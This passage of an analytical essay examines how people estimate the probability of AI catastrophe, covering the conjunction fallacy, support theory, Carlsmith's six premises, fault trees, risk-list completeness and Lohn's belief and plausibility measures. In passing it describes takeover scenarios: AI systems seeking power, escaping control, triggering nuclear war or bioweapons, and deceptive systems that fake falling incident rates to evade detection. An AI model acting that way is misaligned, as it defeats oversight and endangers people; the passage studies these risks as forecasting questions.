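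The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The geometric mean, which a few very high answers distort less than an ordinary average, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The estimate for the more detailed scenario was more than three times as high, even though adding an event to a scenario cannot make it more probable.

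Students made the same mistake when they estimated the probability of a flood in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people. One group put it at 2.2%, but another group put the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

Some details persuade much more than others. In one question, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the researchers made the man over 55 a second, unrelated person, the figure fell to 29%, so much of the effect came from the link between age and heart attacks. Motives have a similar effect. Students read about a businessman under police investigation, and 23% ranked it as more likely that he had killed one of his employees than that he was a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% when the statement added that he had killed the employee to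 stop him talking to the police.

Accounts of AI catastrophe often contain details that make them sound more likely. Many people find "An AI system kills everyone" bizarre. "An AI system kills everyone because they might switch it off" probably sounds more likely to many of them, because it supplies a motive they may not have thought of, but it is less probable. Setting the scenario in Ohio probably wouldn't make it sound more likely to anyone.

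But the Istanbul result does not show that the longer story got too much credit. Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the rule. Someone who had not thought of Poland could reasonably raise their estimate when the question pointed out an obvious possible cause of a suspension. Since a suspension must be at least as probable as a suspension with an invasion, at least one of the averages must be wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have believed the story too readily, or the others may have overlooked the most likely cause. This explanation does not apply to the Linda experiment, because each student saw both statements.

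Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make fewer such errors when a question asks for a count instead of a probability, for example how many of 100 men have had a heart attack. Someone assessing an AI scenario can likewise ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures a pandemic occurs, and in how many of those an AI system started it. The second number obviously cannot exceed the first.

### Imagining an event

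Writing a scenario may affect its author as much as its readers. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but the two groups' predictions of its win-loss record did not differ in the same way.

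Carroll also asked some of the students to explain the imagined event, and their answers were no different from those of students who only imagined it. He concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easy to picture, even if nobody has worked out its causes.

Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He attributed the effect to people temporarily assuming that what they are explaining or imagining is true, and asking how well it would account for the evidence. This changes what information they look for and how they judge it, and makes the alternatives seem less plausible. If Koehler is right, a researcher who spends six months on a detailed takeover story should trust their p(doom) less at the end than at the start, unless they also learned something about the world.

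The effect applies to whichever outcome people imagine, including a good one. The students who imagined a Ford victory came to think it more likely. Yudkowsky and Soares invite doubters to write a detailed story in which everything goes well, and writing it would probably make the doubters more confident of that outcome.

### Why lists of scenarios inflate the total

Someone who worries about relying on one vivid story might write several different ones. But this can push the total too high, for reasons that Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, s, which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. When someone compares a hypothesis A with an alternative B, the judged probability of A is:

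s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Breaking a vague description into specific possibilities, which psychologists call unpacking, usually increases its support. With made-up numbers, suppose that "AI catastrophe" has a support of 1 and "no AI catastrophe" a support of 9, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 10%. An author then replaces "AI catastrophe" with an engineered plague, an attack on power grids and a takeover by machines, each with a support of 0.8. The total support is 2.4, and the judged probability rises to 2.4 / 11.4, or 21%. If someone then unpacks "no AI catastrophe" into successful regulation, a technical slowdown and so on, and this doubles its support to 18, the judged probability falls to 12%, although nobody has learned anything new about AI at either step.

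In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found the effect in hospital doctors. They gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain. Half the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy or "none of the above". The other half saw the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%, while the second gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. The longer list also lowered the estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

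In another test, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which together covered every possibility: he would die in hospital, die within a year of leaving, live between one and ten years, or live longer than that. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164% instead of 100%. A report on AI risk would inflate its total in the same way if it added a virologist's estimate of the chance of an engineered plague to a security specialist's estimate of the chance of a cyberattack.

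Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% recommended a brain scan. When it also listed four more serious possibilities, 32% did, although both groups knew that many diagnoses were possible. The longer list may have reminded some students of illnesses they had forgotten, in which case it probably improved their decisions. In an older experiment with fault trees, people similarly neglected whatever the diagram left out.

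Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting predictions from political experts, tested whether imagining more futures would improve their judgement. Econlib (2006) describes "scenario consultants" who try to cure overconfidence in business clients by having them construct full stories about different futures. Tetlock had his experts do the same for the possible break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that the exercises pushed the experts' probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes to a total above 1. The effect was stronger among the flexible thinkers he called foxes, who were otherwise the better forecasters, apparently because they found it easier to take each new story seriously.

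Probabilities that add up to more than 100% cannot all be right, so this is an error whatever the truth about Canada. It is also one of the easier errors to correct: a group that has written ten AI scenarios can add the option "none of these, and no catastrophe", check that the scenarios do not overlap, and require the probabilities to add up to 100%.

### Multiplying steps and combining routes

Suppose a pathway has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole pathway is:

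0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.262, or about 26%

Each step is likely, but the sequence is not. Now suppose that there are three such pathways to the same catastrophe, and that they are independent. Each fails to happen with a probability of 0.738, so the probability that at least one of them happens is:

1 − 0.738 × 0.738 × 0.738 = 0.598, or about 60%

The first calculation depends on the words "if all the earlier ones have happened". If an analyst instead gives each step 80% in isolation, the probability that all six happen could be anywhere from 0% to 80%. It is 80% if the steps all depend on the same fact, so that they happen together or not at all, and 0% if in every case at least one step fails, which is possible because six 20% chances of failure add up to more than 100%.

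A less extreme example is more realistic. Suppose the first dangerous AI systems are equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system succeeds at each step 95% of the time and a weak one 65% of the time, an average of 80%. The probability of completing all six steps is about 41%, whereas multiplying the 80% average across six steps gives 26%. The true figure is higher because a system that has completed five steps is probably a strong one, so its chance of completing the sixth is 91%.

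Dependence between routes usually lowers the total. If the three pathways begin with the same step, for example that somebody builds a sufficiently capable system, they all fail together whenever that step fails. The more steps they share, the less the extra pathways add:

| Steps that the three pathways share | Probability that at least one happens |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| the first | 56% |
| the first three | 45% |
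| the first five | 33% |
| all six | 26% |

The total can also be higher than 60%. If only one of the pathways can happen, their probabilities add up to 79%. But AI scenarios are more likely to share steps than to exclude each other, since nearly all of them require a capable system that somebody has failed to control.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from AI by multiplying probabilities is a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered only the period up to 2070 and one class of pathways, in which AI systems seek power that nobody intended them to have. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

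| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced skills that can plan and understand their strategic position | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek unintended power than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
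| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

A total like this is very sensitive to the numbers that go into it. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% would lift the result from 5% to almost 12%, and few people could say with confidence whether 40% or 60% is right. The original 5% was therefore too imprecise to justify treating 5% and 10% as different conclusions, and the revision does not mean that he had discovered a large mistake.

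Carlsmith wanted the probability of power-seeking catastrophe as a whole, so he tried to choose premises that every such scenario would have to satisfy. Each premise covers a vast number of scenarios, and none names a company, a weapon or a year, so they are not details in the sense of the conjunction rule. Someone who rejects his 5% can point to the premise they disagree with, which they could not do if he had only announced a p(doom).

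### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks calculations of this kind are biased towards low answers, and he calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 prediction by Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

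According to Yudkowsky, people who multiply the probabilities of stages tend to make three mistakes. First, they don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has survived five of Silver's stages must be much stronger than he looked in 2015, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be far above 50%, just as the AI system in the example above had a 91% chance at its last step. Second, they avoid probabilities close to 100%. Ten stages at 99% each have a combined probability of 90%, but someone who cautiously puts each one at 90% gets 35%. Third, they forget that there may be more than one way past a stage.

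His warning is reasonable, but it does not show that any particular estimate is too low. One nomination is weak evidence against Silver's method, because events with a 2% probability sometimes happen. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and gave one premise 95%, so a critic has to show that he made these conditional estimates badly. A forecaster who doesn't break the question into stages has to rely on a single overall impression, and Tversky and Kahneman showed how easily a plausible cause or a motive can distort one.

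Yudkowsky has warned against errors in both directions. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he wrote that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible even though it makes the event less probable. This warning is compatible with the other, because this one is about people who hear a story and the other is about people who multiply out a list of probabilities. But someone could easily use the first against other people's scenarios and the second against other people's doubts about their own.

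### Is AI risk disjunctive?

A risk is disjunctive if any one of several pathways is enough to bring it about. The AI risk researcher Kaj Sotala has argued that discussion of AI catastrophe focuses too much on one story, in which a research group builds a superintelligence that escapes and takes over the world. Critics correctly point out that this story has many specific details. Sotala replied by listing alternatives at each stage of the story.

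For example, an AI system may not have to escape. Its owners might release it for profit, because a competitor has already released one, because they think it deserves freedom, because they believe it is safe, or because they are terrorists. Or it might remain under nominal control while a company follows all its advice, because the advice has always been good and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it. It also does not need to be a superintelligence if it is good enough at one dangerous thing, such as biological warfare. It might act before it is sure of winning if it expects a rival AI system to act first.

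Soares has similarly argued that survival, rather than catastrophe, depends on a long list of conditions. Researchers have to solve the technical problem of alignment, the organisations that build AI have to use the solution, and the rest of the world must not undo their work. In his view, the result is ruin if any one of these conditions fails.

Tversky and Kahneman give Sotala and Soares some support. They observe that when people judge probabilities by constructing scenarios, they rate an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, above an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan failing. A company's plan for developing AI safely is a series of likely steps, so this evidence suggests that people will tend to trust it too much.

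Sotala's alternatives raise the total probability less than their number suggests, because they mostly provide ways past a single stage and so can only make that stage more likely. In the six-step example, if there are so many ways past one step that it becomes certain, the probability of the pathway rises only from 26% to 33%, because the other five steps remain uncertain. To raise it much further, a writer would have to find alternatives for most of the steps. Long lists of alternatives also inflated the estimates of Tetlock's experts, so someone who finds a disjunctive argument convincing should check how much each item adds.

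Soares's version has a different weakness, which is that the answer depends on which outcome the author chooses to break into steps. If survival needs six things to go right, and each has an 80% chance given the others, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. If catastrophe instead needs six things to go wrong, with the same 80% chances, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. So if multiplying stages unfairly makes catastrophe look improbable, it can do the same to survival.

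One way to settle this is to ask whether each item on a list is necessary. People might survive even if researchers never solve alignment, for example if governments prevent anyone from deploying the most capable systems. Solving alignment may therefore not belong on Soares's list in its simple form. People might also die even if no AI system seeks power, because someone could use an obedient system to make a pathogen. Carlsmith did not intend his 5% estimate to cover that case. To find out whether an item is necessary, an analyst has to think about particular pathways, if only to look for one that leads to the same outcome without it.

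### Walsh's five scenarios

In September 2026 Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, responded to Coxon's warning by ranking five ways in which AI might kill everyone. He says in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that the list runs roughly from the vaguest to the most precise, and also from the least probable to the most probable:

1. A superintelligence kills everyone in a way that people cannot imagine.
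2. A superintelligence with a badly specified goal, such as making paperclips, uses up the planet to achieve it.
3. A superintelligence releases a new bioweapon, as in one ending of *AI 2027*.
4. AI starts a nuclear war, by getting into the chain of command or by feeding false intelligence to the military.
5. AI damages jobs, politics, public information and human relationships until society breaks down.

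Walsh ranks the more specific stories as more probable. This resembles the Linda error, but it is coherent as long as his five scenarios are separate possibilities, because the conjunction rule only compares an event with another event that contains it. For example, snow in Oslo next January is a more precise prediction than some unknown disaster in Europe, and also far more probable.

Whether they are separate depends on how one reads the first scenario. If it means that a superintelligence uses a method nobody has thought of, it excludes bioweapons and could well be less probable than they are. If it means that a superintelligence kills everyone somehow, and nobody can say in advance how, it includes the third scenario, the bioweapon. It must then be at least as probable as that scenario, and the ranking breaks the conjunction rule. People who say that the details don't matter usually mean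 the second reading. Walsh objects that superintelligence may still be some distance away, but this counts equally against his paperclip and bioweapon scenarios, which also involve a superintelligence.

Some of the other scenarios overlap without one containing the other. The paperclip story describes a motive and the bioweapon story a method, so an AI system could release a virus and then make paperclips. The scenarios also differ in outcome. Walsh thinks existing nuclear weapons might kill half of humanity, mostly through famine, so his fourth scenario, as he describes it, would not kill everyone. A nuclear war that kills half of humanity could easily be more probable than extinction by bioweapon, but we couldn't infer from that which is the more likely route to extinction.

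Walsh's favourite scenario is also less precise than its position suggests. He names several causes of social decline, but says little about how a broken society would lead to human extinction. If all the causes have to occur together, the scenario is less probable than any one of them. If any one is enough, it is several scenarios under one heading, which may be why it seems so likely. He introduces it by saying that "it doesn't take a lot of imagination". Carroll's experiments suggest that this is a reason for caution, because people mistake what is easy to imagine for what is likely.

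Even so, Walsh is reasonable to prefer precise scenarios, because they are easier to check. He reports that researchers at Stanford used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the genetic sequences to a mail-order laboratory and got the viruses back in test tubes. This evidence should raise a reader's estimate of the probability of at least one step in the bioweapon scenario. It should also raise their estimate of the probability that AI will kill people by some means, since that includes bioweapons. The conjunction rule compares the probabilities of two claims given the same evidence. New evidence for a detail can make both claims more probable, but the more detailed one can never be more probable than the other.

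### A scenario's probability and its lessons

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, establish that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability, but that they are misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities. The bounds follow from the conjunction rule. If careful work shows that one pathway has a 1% chance, the catastrophe it leads to has at least a 1% chance, whatever the other pathways are.

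A scenario can also be useful when its probability is close to zero. In Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, Holden Karnofsky tells a deliberately concrete story and warns that its details are therefore very unlikely to match the future. In the story, AI systems misbehave and companies train them not to. Incidents become rarer, and someone at a leading company makes a chart to show that more powerful models cause fewer of them. A colleague objects that the systems may only be getting better at avoiding detection.

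Measuring whether unwanted behaviour becomes rarer as models improve would not be enough to settle the dispute between Barnett and Yudkowsky, because a deceptive system could fake the same trend. Settling it would also require evidence that the system could not fake, such as a reliable way to read its internal workings. Karnofsky's story begins with AI systems that handle customer service, but his point would hold equally well if they prepared tax returns.

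Researchers can also learn from a scenario by failing to make it work. In Scientific American, a member of a RAND team described how the team set aside its scepticism and tried to work out how AI could drive humans extinct. The researchers examined whether an AI system could do this using nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would want to. They found that it would be very hard, though not quite impossible, and they don't think nuclear weapons would be enough. They could reach that judgement about nuclear weapons only by following the scenario in detail to the point where some people would still be alive.

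## Can a list of pathways be complete, and can the missing part be estimated?

The RAND team's findings about nuclear war, pathogens and climate change cannot rule out a fourth route to extinction. If the value of analysis depends on how much of the total risk it covers, then it depends heavily on the size of the unlisted risk, which is the risk from pathways nobody has written down.

### Why the list stays open

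People can complete a list when fixed rules generate every item on it. A padlock with three dials of ten digits has exactly 1,000 combinations, so someone could list them all. But an AI catastrophe would happen in an open system, where people keep adding new parts and change their behaviour when they learn of a danger.

New technology adds pathways that earlier analysts could not have listed. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) collected examples of how experts miss pathways to disaster. One was the insecticide DDT, which was widely used before scientists had considered its possible side effects.

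Safety measures can also add pathways. Slovic and colleagues describe how dams and levees give people a false sense of security, so more of them build on the flood plain. Floods become rarer, but each one does so much more damage that the average yearly loss rises. A company that installs software to monitor its AI agents might likewise start leaving them unattended for days. An analyst who had listed the dangers of closely supervised agents would then need a new list.

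Causes also combine. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for the safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems, which were supposed to be independent. A list of 24 causes allows 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which they occur. Most of these combinations are probably harmless, but an analyst can't know which ones without checking. Critics have long complained that nuclear risk studies cannot be complete.

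### Exhaustive lists and informative lists

It is easy to make a list of pathways complete by using broad categories. For example, every AI catastrophe, including those nobody can imagine, will be either deliberate or not deliberate. But these categories are too broad for an engineer to act on. A specific pathway, such as an agent stealing a password and reaching the grid's controls, is far more useful to a grid operator, who can protect the password, but it leaves out almost everything else that could go wrong.

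The AI Risk Repository, a database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, contains a list of each kind. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected the risks named in other people's frameworks and sorted them in two ways. The newest edition, from March 2026, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents.

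One of their classifications sorts risks by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each of these three categories also has an "other" option, so every risk has a place. They labelled 35% of risks intentional and 35% unintentional. They labelled the rest "other", mostly because the original descriptions did not make the intention clear, so even a category with only two logically possible answers needed a third option in practice.

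The other classification sorts risks by subject, such as fraud, cyberattacks or competition between developers. Slattery and colleagues began with an existing scheme for language models that had six areas, and soon found risks that did not fit. The most common were failures of AI systems themselves, attacks on those systems, and competition or weak governance. They added a seventh area and new subdivisions, then kept testing the scheme on more risks and revising it until every relevant risk fit. The newest edition has 24 subdomains, one more than the original. The extra one covers risks from many AI systems interacting, which is the sort of gap in a list that an open system produces.

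Adding "other" makes an informative list complete, but that entry doesn't describe any of the possibilities it covers. A better compromise is to divide the possibilities into categories that logically cover every case, at a point where people can act. In the blackout example, a region without power for a week must have either equipment that no longer works or working equipment that nobody has switched back on. These categories cover every cause, including unknown ones, and the operator can prepare for both by storing spare transformers and practising restarts. But this division doesn't help the operator decide how to keep attackers out. A list that gives more detail about how a harm begins is likely to miss more of the ways it could begin.

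### Fault trees

Engineers often organise their lists as a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of events could cause a failure. The failure goes at the top. Below it, an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins events that must all happen. The engineer keeps dividing events until those at the bottom are simple enough to estimate.

In the blackout model, an OR gate joins the unprompted attack to the attack ordered by a gang. An AND gate then joins any attempt to the two remaining steps, reaching the controls and causing a week-long outage. The chances that the two attacks don't happen are 0.95 and 0.70, so the tree gives the same yearly total as before:

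(1 − 0.95 × 0.70) × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%

The arithmetic covers only the branches that someone drew. Suppose the operator uses its own AI system to balance supply and demand, and the system misreads its data, damages the equipment and causes a blackout. The tree omits this blackout because it didn't start with an attack. Adding it under an OR gate can only raise the total, so an incomplete tree gives a minimum for the risk if the other figures are right.

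*Facts vs. Fears* reproduces a 1974 fault tree for radioactive waste buried in a salt mine. It includes geological faulting, volcanic activity, a badly sealed shaft and even a large meteorite. It has a branch for people who drill into the waste by accident, but none for people who dig it up on purpose.

### What happens when someone removes the branches

In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein had already tested whether people notice such omissions. They used a tree for a car that fails to start, with six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". They asked people to imagine 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and to divide them among the branches.

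A group of 93 people saw the full tree and gave "all other problems" an average of 7.8%. Another 29 saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The full-tree group had given those three branches a total of 39%, so the second group should have given "all other problems" 46.8%. They gave it only 14%. They assigned most of the missing probability to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2%. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, made the same mistake.

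The researchers then repeated the test with professional car mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw one with branches missing.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Given to "all other problems" | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
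| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

"Correct" here means consistent with the estimates of people who saw the full tree, not with measurements of why cars fail. The 7.8% from the full tree may also have been too low.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to the correct branch, whereas students who saw the same shortened tree moved 16%, so Slovic and colleagues seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The groups of mechanics were small, but a later article, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully. So expertise probably helps, but an expert's estimate of what is missing from a list is still likely to be too low.

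*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible causes of the error. People may not think of the missing problems, may be unsure which problems each heading covers, or may trust whoever drew the tree. Such trust is reasonable if the tree's author is competent, because a competent author would normally include the battery. But it misleads readers when the author has missed something and they take its absence as evidence that it doesn't matter.

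In a follow-up experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. A short list can therefore make the total risk look too small, just as a long list of vivid scenarios can make it look too large. Someone who reads an AI report about plagues and cyberattacks will probably give too little weight to other dangers, even if the report ends by warning that they exist. This is a good reason for outside reviewers to write their own list of pathways before they read the developer's.

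### How much of the combined list each framework covers

The repository gives a rough measure of how much real lists leave out. Slattery and colleagues found that the average framework covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20, so the average framework missed two thirds of the combined list and the most thorough missed four subdomains.

In the repository's original 2024 edition, the average framework mentioned 34% of what were then 23 subdomains, according to MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. The repository has since added 31 documents, but the average is still about a third. The highest coverage by any framework has risen from 70% to 83%.

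The frameworks omit some risks much more often than others. More than 75% covered the safety and failures of AI systems, but only 7% covered risks from interacting AI systems and 3% covered the welfare of AI systems. A company that used a single framework as its checklist would very likely have missed the risks from interacting AI systems.

Low coverage is not always a fault. A paper about language models has no reason to include robots, and a paper on catastrophes can reasonably leave out job quality. The score also weights all subdomains equally, because the repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are. A framework therefore loses as many points for omitting environmental harm as for omitting weapons and mass harm.

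The combined list's main limitation is that it includes only what people have published. A framework that addresses 20 of the 24 subdomains covers 83% of the published subjects, which could be a much smaller share of what might happen. The list also looks more complete than it is because its categories are so broad. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 entries in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. In the same period, the number of subdomains rose by only one. A subdomain that includes cyberattacks, every kind of weapon and "mass harm" can absorb many new pathways before anyone needs to add another subdomain, so the small increase doesn't show that researchers had already found nearly all the important subjects, although they may have.

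### Counting the pathways that appear only once

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a collection is missing. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good-Turing estimate uses the items that have appeared exactly once:

P(next mention is new) ≈ number of items mentioned once / total number of mentions

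Suppose a researcher reads some reports and counts 200 mentions of AI catastrophe pathways. Engineered viruses come up often, but 30 pathways appear only once. The estimated chance that the next mention will be of a pathway not yet on the list is 30 / 200, or 15%.

This works because 30 of the 200 mentions would each have been new to someone who had read only the other 199. The next mention should have about the same chance of being new, 15%, provided that it comes from the same source as the others. If nearly everything has already appeared several times, the researcher has probably found most of what these authors would mention.

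The 15% is the estimated chance that the next pathway an author mentions will be unlisted. It is not the share of the risk that is unlisted, because authors do not mention pathways in proportion to their danger. They may write about engineered viruses 40 times because viruses are easy to explain. The 30 rare pathways could account for most of the risk or almost none of it without changing the count. A pathway that depends on a future invention might be the most dangerous of all and never appear in any report.

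The method also assumes that the mentions are independent. If 20 authors copy the same ten pathways from one influential paper, there are 200 mentions and no pathway appears only once. The estimate falls to 0%, although the 20 authors added nothing to that paper's list. AI risk researchers read and cite each other, so this is a realistic problem.

The estimate also depends on how the pathways are categorised. A researcher who counts a virus made in a university laboratory and one made in a company laboratory as different pathways will find many more pathways that are mentioned only once. With the repository's 24 broad subdomains, the estimate would have to be below 2%, because at most 24 of the 1,506 risks that Slattery and colleagues managed to classify could be the only one in their category. They had also adjusted those categories until the risks fitted.

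Engineers can sometimes avoid these problems by counting failures instead of mentions. Slovic and colleagues report that about one new dam in 300 fails when its reservoir first fills, counting failures from every cause, listed or not. If a fault tree for a typical new dam gives a total of only 1 in 1,000, it accounts for less than a third of these failures, so it must omit some causes or give too low a probability for those it includes. Nobody can make this comparison for AI catastrophes, because none has happened. Claims that the known pathways cover most of the risk, or hardly any of it, therefore rest on judgement.

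### Ord's entry for unforeseen risks

One way to account for dangers missing from a list is to estimate their combined probability separately. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the probability that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. He gave about 1 in 10 for AI systems that don't share human values, about 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and another 1 in 30 for "unforeseen" risks from human activity. He put the total at about 1 in 6.

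Ord therefore thought that dangers nobody had identified were as threatening as engineered pandemics, and more threatening than nuclear war and climate change, which he put at about 1 in 1,000 each. Leaving the line out would have lowered his total, and readers might have assumed that the unlisted risk was zero. Readers who disagree with his 1 in 30 can also substitute their own figure and see how the total changes.

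By including the line, Ord acknowledges his ignorance but doesn't reduce it. He warned that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so the figure for unforeseen risks could be anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 10. He had no record of unforeseen catastrophes to calculate it from, and the experiments with fault trees suggest that people usually make this sort of estimate too low.

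His entry is also for unforeseen dangers in general, not unlisted routes to an AI catastrophe, which are already included in his 1 in 10 for AI. An author who wants to show those routes separately has to divide the AI figure in the same way, with one line for the pathways in the report and another for the rest.

### Belief and Plausibility

Ord expressed his ignorance as a probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a probability can hide how little evidence supports it. He proposes two further measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. They are belief, which is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

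In his example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and knows nothing about the other three. How likely is the die to land on a star?

- The observer knows of one star among the six sides, so the Belief in a star is 1/6.
- Two sides are certainly blank and the other four could all have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6.
- One of the three sides that the observer has seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.

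Lohn writes this state of knowledge as a triplet, [C, N, I]. When the question is about AI, C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1. For the die, with a star in place of a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The measures follow from it:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

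Very different triplets can produce the same probability. In one study, a group of people concerned about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe at 0.25, and Lohn shows two of the triplets they might have meant.

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An expert with the triplet in the upper row thinks they have all the relevant evidence and that it points to a one in four chance. An expert with the lower triplet has almost no evidence either way and can rule out very little. If both told a minister "25%", the minister would not know how much more evidence the first expert claims to have.

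The triplets can also show where people disagree. A sceptical group in the same study gave a probability of 0.001, which is 250 times lower than the concerned group's. Lohn points out that both groups could have the same Belief. The sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about how strong the evidence for catastrophe is, and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think the groups meant this, because their reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too, but the researchers asked for only one number, so nobody can be sure.

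His formula for probability ignores I, which amounts to assuming that the unseen sides of the die resemble the ones the observer has seen. Another observer might give each unseen side a 50% chance of having a star. The probability would then be 1/6 + 1/4, or about 42% instead of 33%. With the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], the same change of assumption raises the probability from 25% to almost 50%. The formula also gives a probability of 100% whenever there is slight evidence for a catastrophe and none against it.

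Combining estimates from several experts adds another problem, because the result can depend heavily on the rule used. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If they instead assign the rest to safe outcomes, one standard rule puts both Belief and Plausibility at 0.042, while another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn admits that these varied and sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts who give Belief and Plausibility are still trying to put numbers on something unknowable, and that they have had less practice with these measures than with probabilities. He recommends the measures mainly because they help people think and communicate clearly, and does not claim they are more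 accurate.

The die example also makes ignorance look easier to measure than it is. The observer can set I at 3/6 because a die has six sides. Nobody knows how many pathways to an AI catastrophe exist, so an expert who puts their ignorance at 0.5 is guessing how much they have not seen. That guess may well be too low, for the same reason that the students and mechanics underestimated "all other problems".

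Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on getting these numbers right. He suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and that it won't. If an expert answers "weak" to both, policymakers know that the probability is based on very little evidence.

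## When can an incomplete list change a decision?

A minister who hears that the evidence is weak in both directions still has to choose what to fund. An analyst can help without listing every pathway, as long as the analyst could find something that would change the minister's choice.

### The value of information

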